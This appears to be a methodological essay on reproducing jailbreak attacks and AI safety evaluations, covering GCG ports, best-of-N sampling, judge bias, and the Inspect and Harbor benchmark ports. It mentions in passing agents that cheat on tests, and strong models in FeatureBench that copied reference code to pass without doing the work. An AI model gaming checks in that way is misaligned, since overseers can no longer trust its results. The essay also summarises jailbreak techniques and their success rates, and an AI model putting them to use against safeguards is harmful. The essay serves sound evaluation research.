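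| Attack | Gap | Audit score | Main discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | +0.4 | 16/16 | None that affect the method |
| TrojFill | −9.5 | 15/16 | Extra fallback code that never runs |
| ReNeLLM | +13.5 | 13/16 | A fixed temperature where the original varies it |
| ABJ | +4.9 | 12/16 | A different helper model, because the original's provider was unavailable |

The audit is good evidence that these four ports contain the main steps of the originals, but it does not explain their scores. ReNeLLM lost one point for its temperature, and the audit does not show how much of the 13.5-point gap, if any, comes from that change. Running the port with the original's varying temperature would help answer this.

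The two attacks that exceeded their papers' results by the most, SATA-MLM and SATA-ELP, were not among the four. The *Jailbreak Foundry* slides describe the checks as targeted rather than exhaustive. For the other 24 ports, the evidence of fidelity comes from the automatic auditor and the matched-setting score. Shared code makes up 82.5% of an implementation on average, so one mistake in it could affect many ports.

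### What papers leave out

To measure how much the original code helps, the team ported each of five attacks twice, once from its paper alone and once from the paper and the code. Access to the code raised the mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The papers had reported a mean of 77.0%.

| Attack | Paper | Port from the paper alone | Port with the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |
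| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |

(The paper-only column comes from subtracting the reported gains from the scores in the main results. The gains average 20.8 points, not the 19.8 that the published means imply, so at least one figure is slightly off.)

GTA is the clearest case for publishing code. It is a multi-turn attack with extensive supporting code, and the port lost almost half its successes without that code. According to *Jailbreak Foundry*, the code mostly supplied details that papers leave implicit, such as default settings, longer background text for a role and strict rules for formatting replies. EquaCode and ABJ gained only about 5 points each from the code. EquaCode is largely a template, which a paper can print in full.

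The code-assisted ports scored higher on average, but in four of the five cases the port written from the paper alone came closer to the published rate. The paper-only ports fell an average of about 10 points short of the published rates, while the code-assisted ports exceeded them by about 9. Using the code is clearly better for getting the strongest attack, but these totals are less useful for judging whether the agents reproduced the published experiment, because the code-assisted ports may contain improvements of their own.

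The choice of attacks probably exaggerates the benefit too. The team picked some of the five because their code-assisted ports had the largest gains over the papers in the main results, so a port that had scored high partly by luck or accidental improvement was more likely to enter the comparison. The paper-only condition may also not have been strictly paper-only for older attacks, whose public code could have been in the coding model's training data.

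### When the logic matches and the score does not

ISA is an attack that rewords a request in two steps. Although the original code was available, the port scored 56% against GPT-4.1, below the 72% the paper reported. The repair pass did not help, and according to its notes, the core logic already matched the original.

The team suspects that the gap comes from details outside the attack itself, such as the system prompt, message formatting, the default limit on reply length, and how the code passes text from the first rewriting step to the second. They add that ISA is sensitive to the quality of the rewording, the judge's instructions and differences between model providers. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them one at a time. Chance may also have contributed. If each score came from 50 requests, a gap of 16 points would be about 1.7 standard errors, and this was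 the lowest of 30 results.

Rerunning the original code on the same model with the same judge would narrow down the cause. If it now scored 56%, the port would not explain the lower score. If it scored 72%, the researcher could run the original's saved prompts through the port's harness. If the score stayed at 72%, the likely cause would be the rewording. If it fell to 56%, the likely cause would be message formatting, reply length or judging.

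### Ports of the GCG attack

*Jailbreak Foundry* leaves out attacks that use a model's gradients. The best known of these is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply with a request when appended to it. At each step, GCG uses gradients to suggest token replacements, tests a batch of candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to begin the reply that the attacker wants.

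*TROPT* (2026), a framework for attacks that search over text, includes a port of GCG and an experiment comparing it with nanoGCG, a popular standalone version. The team ran both programs on the open model Gemma 3 12B, using 15 harmful requests with three seeds each. Both programs had the same settings and, for each seed, the same random starting string. The final loss averaged 0.597 for the port and 0.633 for nanoGCG. The port took about 60 minutes per run and nanoGCG about 149.

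The difference in loss is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation above 0.3 for both programs. The new port did better in 25 of the 45 pairs. If the programs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 55% of the time, so there is no sign that either search is stronger. But treating the runs as independent gives a 90% interval for the gap from −0.16 to +0.09, which is wide enough to include a difference of a quarter of nanoGCG's loss. A paired analysis might narrow the interval. The comparison also covers only the loss, so it doesn't show whether a judge would count the same number of successes for both programs.

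Agreement with nanoGCG also does not establish agreement with the original GCG code. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) points out that nanoGCG includes several changes to the original algorithm. One option remembers earlier candidates, and another replaces several tokens in one step. Against one defended model, the first option had a success rate of 2% and the second 16%. *TROPT* sets both programs to replace one token per step, as the original does, which removes the second difference.

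The starting string can matter even more than the algorithm. In the same experiment, unchanged GCG reached 88% when it started from strings that had worked on earlier training versions of the defended model. An attacker would rarely have access to those versions, but a developer testing its own defence would. A port with identical search code can therefore score very differently from the original if it starts from a different string.

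Experiments that use the same port can also differ because of their settings. The original GCG settings are 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 candidates in total. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), which describes a safety filter for conversations about images, used nanoGCG with at most 100 steps and 64 candidates per step. That is at most 6,400 candidates, one fortieth as many. According to the appendix, most successful attacks needed fewer than 50 steps, but a longer search might have made some of the failed attacks succeed.

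### Whether rates from different papers can be compared

The gap between a port's rate and the original's is meaningful only if both rates measure the same thing. The same condition applies to any ranking of attacks from different papers. Chouldechova and colleagues divide this condition into two parts. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and the requests and judge must measure those quantities accurately.

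In a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, an attack that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The researchers generated one reply per request for GCG, but for the other attack they generated 392 and used a scoring model to choose the most promising. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per reply becomes about a 98% chance of at least one success, so much of the gap could come from the number of tries.

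Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with equal numbers of replies. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all the sampling settings, but with the best of 49 replies it rose as the settings made the model's choices more random. Higher randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and a small chance per reply is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

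Plain repetition can therefore rival more elaborate attacks. The same team sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks that allowed about 50 tries, the best scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is unreliable. Still, a paper that reports the best of many tries ought to show that its attack beats simple repetition.

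The second part of the condition fails if the requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in that earlier study and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence about a model's safety, even if a port reproduces that rate exactly.

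Judges can also distort a comparison even if they are equally accurate overall. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

In the team's example, two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The same arithmetic applies when the makers of a port have to replace the judge, so a 14-point gap could appear between two identical attacks.

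Researchers noticed early that judging methods inflated jailbreak scores. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that jailbreak developers probably exaggerate how well their attacks work more often than not. They found that existing scoring methods gave much higher rates than human judges did, and they built StrongREJECT to measure whether a reply contains useful harmful information. In an extreme case, the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored 96% on the keyword check but almost never worked, so someone who reproduced only that score would have wrongly confirmed the attack.

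The problem persists with newer judges because they do not all define success in the same way. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) argues that a paper's apparent progress can depend substantially on which judge it uses. The study compares several scoring methods with human judgments, using the same underlying language model for every method that needs one. This separates the effect of the scoring instructions from the effect of the model that follows them.

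A common harness removes some of these differences. *Jailbreak Foundry* also ran its 30 ports on ten target models with the same set of requests and the same GPT-4o judge. On GPT-4, attacks that refine a prompt using the target's replies averaged 71.5%, and those that try many independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with the first group averaging 26.8% and the second 50.9%. An accurate ranking from a paper that tested only GPT-4 would therefore have been misleading for GPT-5.1.

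The harness runs each attack with the settings from its own paper, so effort varies between attacks. Some, including PAIR and GTA, use far more text per request than others. Testing an attack in only one configuration also misses requests that it can break in others. Maple and colleagues compared the share of requests broken by at least one configuration of an attack with the success rate of its best single configuration. The combined share was 18 to 33 percentage points higher across two types of attack and three target models. Two ports could therefore match on the best configuration and still differ on many of the requests that only the other configurations break.

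Later readers can correct for such differences only if the original team saved enough detail. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and that their code often omits the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their own comparison because the saved data from earlier experiments was not detailed enough. A file with every reply and its request, settings and verdict would let others recompute the success rate for one try or for many.

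## Ports of evaluation code

Researchers port evaluations as well as attacks. A published evaluation usually comes with its own harness, so anyone who wants to run ten of them on a new model has to get ten programs working, each with its own way of calling the model and reporting scores. With a common framework, they need only one program, which runs every evaluation in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs develop one such framework, Inspect, which offers more than 200 evaluations.

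A shared format saves more work for *agents*, programs that let a model use tools such as a command line. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ports of more than 80 benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) to a framework called Harbor, which supports 22 agents. Connecting every agent to every benchmark separately would take 80 × 22 = 1,760 connections, compared with 80 + 22 = 102 through a shared format.

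A port can also change what an evaluation measures. The examples in the table come from a port of MACHIAVELLI, a test of ethical behaviour; UK AISI's *CORE-Bench*, which documents a port of a test for research agents; and the Harbor ports that Shi and colleagues describe.

| Part of the evaluation | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The Harbor port of SWE-Lancer rewrites instructions meant for a Python-only program so that they suit an agent in a terminal |
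| History | MACHIAVELLI shows the model only the current scene of a game |
| Answer parsing | The CORE-Bench port ignores punctuation at the end of an answer |
| Missing values | MACHIAVELLI's original code treats a missing score as zero |
| Limits | The original CORE-Bench stops an agent after $4 of model use per task, but the port has no fixed limit |
| Judge | The Harbor port of SpreadsheetBench replaces Windows-only software with LibreOffice and makes 11 corrections to the scoring code |
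| Averaging | ResearchCodeBench weights each piece of code by its number of lines, so a plain average would give a different score |

### MACHIAVELLI in Inspect

In MACHIAVELLI, a model plays text adventure games, choosing from a numbered list of actions in each scene to unlock achievements. The benchmark also counts how often the model seeks power, makes characters worse off or commits violations such as killing, stealing and spying. A language model labeled the scenes for these counts, and its labels agreed well with human ones. A player that chooses at random scores 100 on every measure. Lower scores mean more ethical play, except on the achievement measure.

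In 2026 a programmer ported MACHIAVELLI to Inspect, partly because a new model may be more capable but less ethical than its predecessor, so such tests are worth repeating for each generation. In the original code, the programmer found details that are easy to miss in the paper. For example, the paper mentions only briefly that the model receives the current scene with no history. A porter who missed this might let the framework keep the whole conversation, and the model's input would then include its earlier actions in the game.

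The second detail was that the original program picks an action at random and continues the game if the model's reply contains no usable choice number. The programmer could not find this rule in the paper. Someone writing a port from the paper alone would have to invent a rule, perhaps asking the model again or ending the game, and each rule would produce different scores.

### How the fallback mixes ethics with formatting

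With this fallback, a model's ethics score depends partly on how well it follows formatting instructions. Suppose the program has to pick at random in a share $f$ of the scenes, and the model's own choices would earn a score of $S_m$. If the scenes are otherwise similar, the measured score is roughly

$$S = (1-f)\,S_m + 100f$$

A fairly ethical model with $S_m = 40$ would score 70 if half its replies were unreadable. A model that behaves worse than chance, with $S_m = 150$, would improve to 125. If none of the replies were readable, both models would score about 100. (In a real game a random choice also changes which scenes come next, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect.)

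Replies that the code can't parse are a realistic problem. The programmer found that Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, almost always began its replies with a remark about needing to think carefully, although it was instructed to give only a number and its extended thinking mode was off. A strict parser would reject such a reply even if a clear choice followed. A lenient parser that took the first number would read "of the 4 options, I choose 2" as a choice of 4.

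The fallback also ties the score to the random-number stream. Suppose the model gives one unreadable reply in game A and one in game B, and both games share a stream. If someone improves the parser so that it can read the reply in game A, the reply in game B gets a different draw. The program may then pick a different action in game B, although the model's reply is the same. A separate stream for each game and scene would prevent this.

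A port meant to match the original should keep the fallback and report how often the program used it, so that readers can distinguish a model's bad choices from its formatting errors.

### Missing scores and single runs

MACHIAVELLI's original code did not record every score for every game, and it treated missing scores as zero. This is correct if a score is missing because the behavior it measures did not occur in the game. But zero is also the best possible ethics score, so scores lost through a fault would make the model look more ethical. Suppose a model scores 120 for spying in each of 10 games, and another 20 games have no spying score. The average is 40 if the missing scores count as zero and 120 if the program leaves them out.

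Inspect could not average the results until every game had the same set of scores, so the programmer had to adjust the original code. The failure exposed a default that the original program had applied silently.

The programmer then tested the latest Claude models and a small Qwen model. The models often scored little better than random play, and a few scores were clearly worse than random, such as Claude Opus's for vandalism and Claude Sonnet's for spying. These results are hard to interpret. Each model played each game only once, and Opus played only 24 of the 30 games because the money ran out, so its average covers a different set of games from the others. Comparing all the models on those 24 games would fix this. Scores near 100 may reflect the models' choices, but frequent random fallbacks would also produce them. Counting the unreadable replies would help separate the two explanations.

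The Claude runs also used Inspect's own multiple-choice system, so the method differs slightly from the original. None of the tested models appeared in the original paper, so the scores cannot be used to check whether the port reproduces the published results. Checking this would require a parity experiment with one of the older models, preferably an open one that researchers can still run.

### What Inspect Evals asks of a port

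UK AISI's *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents that work on the Inspect Evals collection, requires an evaluation report for each new evaluation. The agent looks up the original paper and, if possible, selects three models suitable for checking whether the port replicates it. The models must come from at least two companies. The README then gives each model's score with its standard error, along with the paper's human baseline if there is one.

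This can catch large errors, but the budget limits its ability to catch smaller ones. Each model runs on the whole dataset or on as much of it as $5 buys, whichever is cheaper, and the instructions describe fewer than 20 cases as too few for a meaningful evaluation. With 20 cases and a true score of 50%, the standard error is about 11 points, so a port could score 20 points below the paper by chance. If the paper's models are no longer suitable, the agent fills the list with current ones, and the report then shows only that the port runs and gives plausible scores.

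UK AISI also provides a program that searches the records of agents' runs for problems that a total score would hide. By default it looks for correct answers that the judge rejected because of their format, failures with external causes such as missing software, refusals on ethical grounds, and successes the agent achieved by cheating. The format check addresses the same kind of problem as the MACHIAVELLI fallback.

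The CORE-Bench page is a good example of how to declare differences. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers, using 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the easiest version, the agent only has to find answers in the output of a successful run. In the hardest, it has to install the software and run the code itself.

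UK AISI lists several differences between the port and the original implementation. The port has no fixed cost limit, although users can set a token limit worth about $4. It also removes punctuation from the end of questions and answers before comparing them, because the original marked a correct answer wrong if the agent had copied the question without its full stop. Both changes should raise scores or leave them the same. The port also replaces AutoGPT with a simpler default agent, and UK AISI reports lower accuracy than the paper at every difficulty level as a result.

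The port changes several things at once, so it is unclear how much the agent affects the score. The more generous scoring may have offset part of the loss. Running AutoGPT in the port with a $4 limit and the original punctuation rule would show whether the rest of the code matches. Even without that test, readers know not to compare the port's default score directly with the paper's, whereas readers of the MACHIAVELLI paper had no way to know about its fallback.

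### Parity experiments in Harbor

Harbor has a stricter procedure. Every port must include an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a *reference solution*, a correct answer that the tests should accept. A program first checks the port's style, format and documentation, and checks for a successful run of the reference solutions. One to three trained reviewers then examine the port and its parity results, and the team lead gives final approval. Shi and colleagues count more than 10,000 review comments across all the ports.

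Running the reference solutions often exposes faults in the original benchmark. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, 15 of the published solutions were invalid and nine others timed out. The port's developers also found that the scoring program silently rejected any solution file that did not end with a newline, so they added one where it was missing.

For the parity experiment, the team normally runs the original and the port three times each, with the same agent, tools, prompt, model and settings. Unlike the *Jailbreak Foundry* team, it reruns the original instead of relying on the published score.

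Many benchmarks, however, were designed for a model that answers a prompt directly, without an agent. For these, the team adds an agent to a copy of the original code and compares the port with that modified copy rather than with the published experiment. A match suggests that the conversion to Harbor's format did not change the results, but it does not show that the port would reproduce the scores in the paper.

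Some comparisons go through an intermediate port. For Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the team compared the original with an older port, using two runs, and then compared the older port with the Harbor port, using one run. Two losses, each too small to notice in its own comparison, could add up to a larger one.

Parity data also do not cover all the ports. Shi and colleagues list 41 ports that they left out of their main evaluation and name only nine of these as having completed parity experiments. The other 32 include DevEval, a software-engineering benchmark, and CL-Bench, a test of learning from context. The claim that the team validated more than 80 ports through parity experiments is therefore too broad.

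### What three runs can show

Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* requires the two sides' score ranges to overlap for them to match. If the lowest score on one side is above the highest on the other, the port fails, even if the averages are close. Shi and colleagues describe a different criterion, under which the averages must agree to within a margin consistent with their standard errors.

Two invented cases show how the overlap rule works.

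| Case | Original | Port | Gap between averages | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tasks solved out of 63 | 29, 25, 23 | 22, 23, 27 | 2.6 points | Yes |
| B, percentage solved | 16, 16, 14 | 10, 2, 7 | 9.0 points | No |

In case A the port passes. The gap of about 3 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.7 points, so there is no sign of a fault. But with only three runs per side, the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 11 points. The original solved 41% of the tasks, so the port could be losing a quarter of the original's successes. The port would fail an equivalence test with a margin of five points, or even ten.

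In case B the port fails, with a gap of 3.7 standard errors. It solves less than half as many tasks as the original, so it is right to look for a fault before accepting the port. Its scores vary widely, from 2% to 10%, and some runs may have crashed or timed out.

The overlap rule has an odd property. If a port is perfectly faithful and no two scores are equal, each way of dividing six scores between the two sides is equally likely. There are 20 ways, and in two of them one side gets all the highest scores. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

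$$\frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}} = 10\%$$

If a port passes whenever its range of results overlaps the original's, a faithful port will fail by chance 33% of the time with two runs per side and less than 1% of the time with five. More runs make these false alarms rarer, but they also widen the ranges, so a port that is slightly worse than the original becomes more likely to pass. An equivalence test does not have this weakness.

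Harbor's instructions for investigating a mismatch are better than the rule itself. A contributor must first fix any crashes and read the records of the agent's runs, and may not simply rerun the experiment in the hope of a match. The contributor then lists the tasks that only the original solved and those that only the port solved. If the lists are about equally long, chance is a likely explanation, but if one is much longer, the port probably has a fault. A task that sometimes succeeds in the original but fails in every run of the port also points to a fault. The contributor can run just a few highly variable tasks 5 to 10 times, which costs much less than repeating the whole benchmark.

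Equal lists are weaker evidence than the instructions suggest, because a port can gain and lose the same number of tasks for different reasons. Comparing the lists with those from two runs of the original would help. Anyone can repeat part of this analysis, because Harbor requires a published file for each port with the score of every run, the model's exact identifier and the agent's version.

### The GAIA2 fault

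GAIA2 tests agents in a simulated set of apps, where new events can occur while the agent works. After porting it, Shi and colleagues found tasks that no agent could pass. The judge was waiting for a simulated event that the port never triggered. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Code agent took 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty lists of notifications.

The fault was discovered while the team was selecting the hardest tasks from all its ports for a new benchmark, Harbor-Index. The team kept tasks that three leading models solved in at most a third of their attempts, then had people review the ones that passed an automated check. All four GAIA2 tasks that reached the reviewers had the fault. A search for tasks that models fail will tend to collect broken ones, so this doesn't show that most of GAIA2 was broken. In the team's main evaluation, scores on 68 of 100 GAIA2 tasks varied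 between combinations of model and agent, so a fault that makes every attempt fail could have affected at most 32.

The port had already passed its checks. All 800 reference solutions worked, and the team had run a parity experiment on 100 tasks, with two runs per side. But both checks used the mode that runs GAIA2's own default agent. The port's other mode gives standard agents such as Claude Code access to the simulation through a *sidecar*, a helper program that runs alongside the agent. *Harbor-Index*, Terminal-Bench's announcement of the new benchmark, attributes the fault to the sidecar.

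The parity experiment probably missed the fault because it never used the sidecar. A second one through the sidecar would have been difficult, since the original benchmark had no matching set-up for standard agents. But the team could have sent the reference solutions' actions through the sidecar. Any failure would then have come from a fault in the port, because the same actions had already passed in the other mode.

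Terminal-Bench reports that, for the tasks it chose for Harbor-Index, the team repaired the sidecar and relaxed a GAIA2 judge that had rejected correct agents for taking harmless actions in a different order. Scores from before and after these repairs measure different things, so anyone who cites a GAIA2 score from Harbor needs to give the version of the port.

A reference check can also miss faults when there is only one way to run the task. MMAU tests whether a model understands speech, music and other sounds. Its Harbor port turns the audio into text before the agent sees the task, so the agent cannot hear a speaker's tone of voice, yet some questions are about emotion. The reference solutions still pass because they already contain the answers. In FeatureBench, by contrast, the agent's environment contained the reference code, and stronger models copied it to pass without doing the work.

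A fault like GAIA2's might be harder to notice in a safety test. If the test measures whether an agent misuses an opportunity, and the port never creates the opportunity, every agent gets a perfect safety score. Researchers may take that result as good news, though they would be suspicious if every agent failed a capability test.

### Parity data for safety benchmarks

At least two safety and security benchmarks have parity experiments in Harbor. One is CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can find an input that triggers a known software flaw. Its parity experiment used 10 of 1,507 tasks, so it could detect only a serious fault in the port.

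The other is StrongREJECT, whose scoring method came up earlier. The Harbor port combines 313 harmful requests with 39 jailbreak methods to make 12,207 tasks. It scores a safe refusal as 1, so a higher score means a safer model, and it uses GPT-4o mini as the default judge. For the parity experiment, Shi and colleagues combined 50 requests with three jailbreaks to make 150 tasks. They ran OpenAI's Codex agent with the small model GPT-5 nano three times in both the original benchmark and the port.

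This tests the main path through the port but leaves out 36 of the 39 jailbreaks, so an error in one of their templates would not affect the parity scores. The experiment may also miss errors in the three jailbreaks it covers. Across all the models and agents in the main evaluation, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.92. Suppose the original scored 0.92 in the parity experiment, with the lost points spread evenly over the three jailbreaks. If the port broke one of them so badly that the model refused every request that used it, the port's score would rise only to about 0.95, and the ranges of three runs could still overlap.

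The reference solutions do not fill this gap. All 313 pass, but each pass means only that the judge scored a safe answer as safe. A faulty judge that gave every reply a score of 1 would pass them all too. The port also needs a test with replies that people have rated as harmful, which the judge should score near 0. Comparing the text that the original and the port send to the model would check the jailbreaks on all 12,207 tasks without calling a model, at least for methods that only fill in a fixed template.

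## What a successful or failed reproduction shows

The Harbor port of GAIA2 passed its parity experiment even though some of its tasks were impossible, so a match doesn't rule out a fault. A port can also fail to reproduce a published score when the original result is sound. The table shows what each outcome rules out, or at least makes unlikely, assuming the researcher ran enough cases to exclude chance.

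| Outcome | What it makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | A mistyped number, or one that came from other code or settings | Any fault in the code, test cases or judge |
| Rerun that differs | That the supplied code, settings and seed fully determine the result | Rounding, different software, a changed model or a missing setting, with the claim still true |
| Port that matches | A large fault in only one of the programs | Faults in both programs, faults that cancel, and gaps too small to detect |
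| Port that scores lower | That both programs do the same job under the same conditions | A bug in the port, a detail missing from the paper, a changed model, or an original that counted too many successes |
| Port that scores higher | The same | Extra retries or a lenient judge in the port, a better default setting, or a fault that weakened the original |

When a rerun doesn't match the original result, the size of the difference matters. A rerun of the PAIR experiment that scored 67% instead of 69% would still support the claim that PAIR often gets past Mistral's safeguards. A score of 24%, PAIR's rate after one round, would suggest that a setting was missing.

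The direction of a gap between two programs' scores does not show which program is at fault. DEEPSEC's version of FGSM scored too low because of a fault in the port. The original attack on the self-ensemble exceeded its own bound and so scored higher than Fort's version.

### An identical rerun repeats the fault

Suppose a harness cuts off each reply after 50 tokens to save money, and the judge scores only that part. An attack gets harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests, but 25 of those answers open with a warning that fills all 50 tokens. The judge marks these 25 as harmless, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 35%.

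A colleague reruns the code with the same seed, model and machine. The harness cuts off the same replies at the same token, the judge counts the same 35 successes, and the output files match byte for byte. Ten more reruns would also give 35%.

The rerun is good evidence that the published number came from this code and these settings, but not that the attack succeeds on 35% of requests, because every run has the same faulty cut-off. A port that copied the cut-off would also match, while one written from the paper, which doesn't mention the cut-off, would score about 60% and look wrong.

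### Separately written programs can fail together

An independent port is better evidence than a rerun because a second author may not make the same mistake. A similar idea underlies *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the majority's answer. This works best when one version's failure on an input does not make another's more likely.

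Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared each program's 241 outputs per test with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested heavily.

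The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same test is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j)$$

If the programs failed independently, their observed failure rates would lead to about 126 shared failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

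About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot the case of 180 degrees.

The formula assumes that every test is equally likely to make a given program fail. If some inputs are harder than others, programs will fail together even when their authors have never met. The experiment therefore shows that writing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent. It doesn't show that the students influenced one another, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined involved both universities.

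### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment used a short program written as a classroom exercise, with too little testing and no strict development process. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

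In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the rival experiments also used students, and that their own programs failed on only 0.07% of tests on average, a lower rate than any rival experiment reported. The study of six programs counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and many of the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

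The reply is convincing on independence, but the objection about scale still partly holds. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs. Ports of attacks are at least similar in size to the students' programs. Those in *Jailbreak Foundry* run from 101 to 1,385 lines, and the students' programs ran from 327 to 1,004. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom. People who write ports should not assume independence either.

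### Ports that share code or a model

Knight and Leveson's students worked only from a specification, but many of the ports in *Jailbreak Foundry* also drew on the original code, so a fault in that code could be copied into the port and counted as faithful reproduction. Ports written from the paper alone avoid this risk, but the original programmer and the porter can still both misread an ambiguous sentence in the paper.

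AI agents may also make the same mistakes as each other. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five agent programs and asked each for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those passed a million more. Two or more programs failed on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

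The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs from several agents and in all three languages had this fault. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed exactly the same tests.

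Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program produced more than half of all the individual failures, so much of the reduction probably came from outvoting it.

Using different models reduces shared failures more than changing the prompt does. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. They compared the reliability gained from a majority vote among three solutions with the gain expected if failures were independent. Solutions from one model achieved 27% of the expected gain, and solutions from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, which a porter is also most likely to overlook.

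It is unclear whether stronger models' errors will be more independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' coding failures were less like those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. None of these studies tested ports of attacks or evaluations.

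### How much a match is worth

A short calculation shows why shared errors matter. Let $f$ be the chance, before anyone writes a port, that the original has a serious fault. Let $m$ be the chance that the port matches if the original is sound, and $s$ the chance that it matches if the original is faulty, usually because the port has the same fault. After a match, the chance that the original is faulty is

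$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{fs}{fs + (1-f)m}$$

The table uses $f = 20\%$ and $m = 90\%$, which are only illustrative.

| Chance of a match if the original is faulty ($s$) | Chance of a fault after a match |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 12.2% |
| 90% | 20.0% |

In the last row, a faulty original is as likely to produce a match as a sound one, so a match provides no information. The second row is a rough guide for ports written by AI agents. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a program that failed any tests failed exactly the same ones as about a quarter of the other 47 programs, on average. That figure is from a single specification, and $s$ could be much higher if the porter copies the original code.

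A second port helps only if it could fail to match where the first port matched. Suppose the first port had a chance $s = 25\%$ of matching a faulty original. If the same model writes the second port and would repeat all its mistakes, another match adds no evidence. If someone else writes it, with an independent 5% chance of matching a faulty original, a second match lowers the chance that the original is faulty from 6.5% to about 0.4%.

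If a port matches a sound original 90% of the time ($m$) and a faulty one 25% of the time ($s$), a mismatch raises the chance that the original is faulty from 20% to 65%. But many methods are hard to port. If $m$ is only 60%, roughly the share of *Jailbreak Foundry* ports that came within five points of the published results, a mismatch raises that chance to just 32%, so the fault is more likely to be in the port.

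### Errors that cancel and ports tuned to match

A port can also match by accident, as in the earlier example where a lenient judge raised a weak port's count from 48 to the original's 60. Running each judge on both sets of saved replies would expose both faults:

| | Original's judge | Port's judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Original's replies** | 60% | 69% |
| **Port's replies** | 48% | 60% |

The scores match when each program is compared as a whole, but the port has a weaker attack (seen by comparing within a column) and a more lenient judge (seen by comparing within a row).

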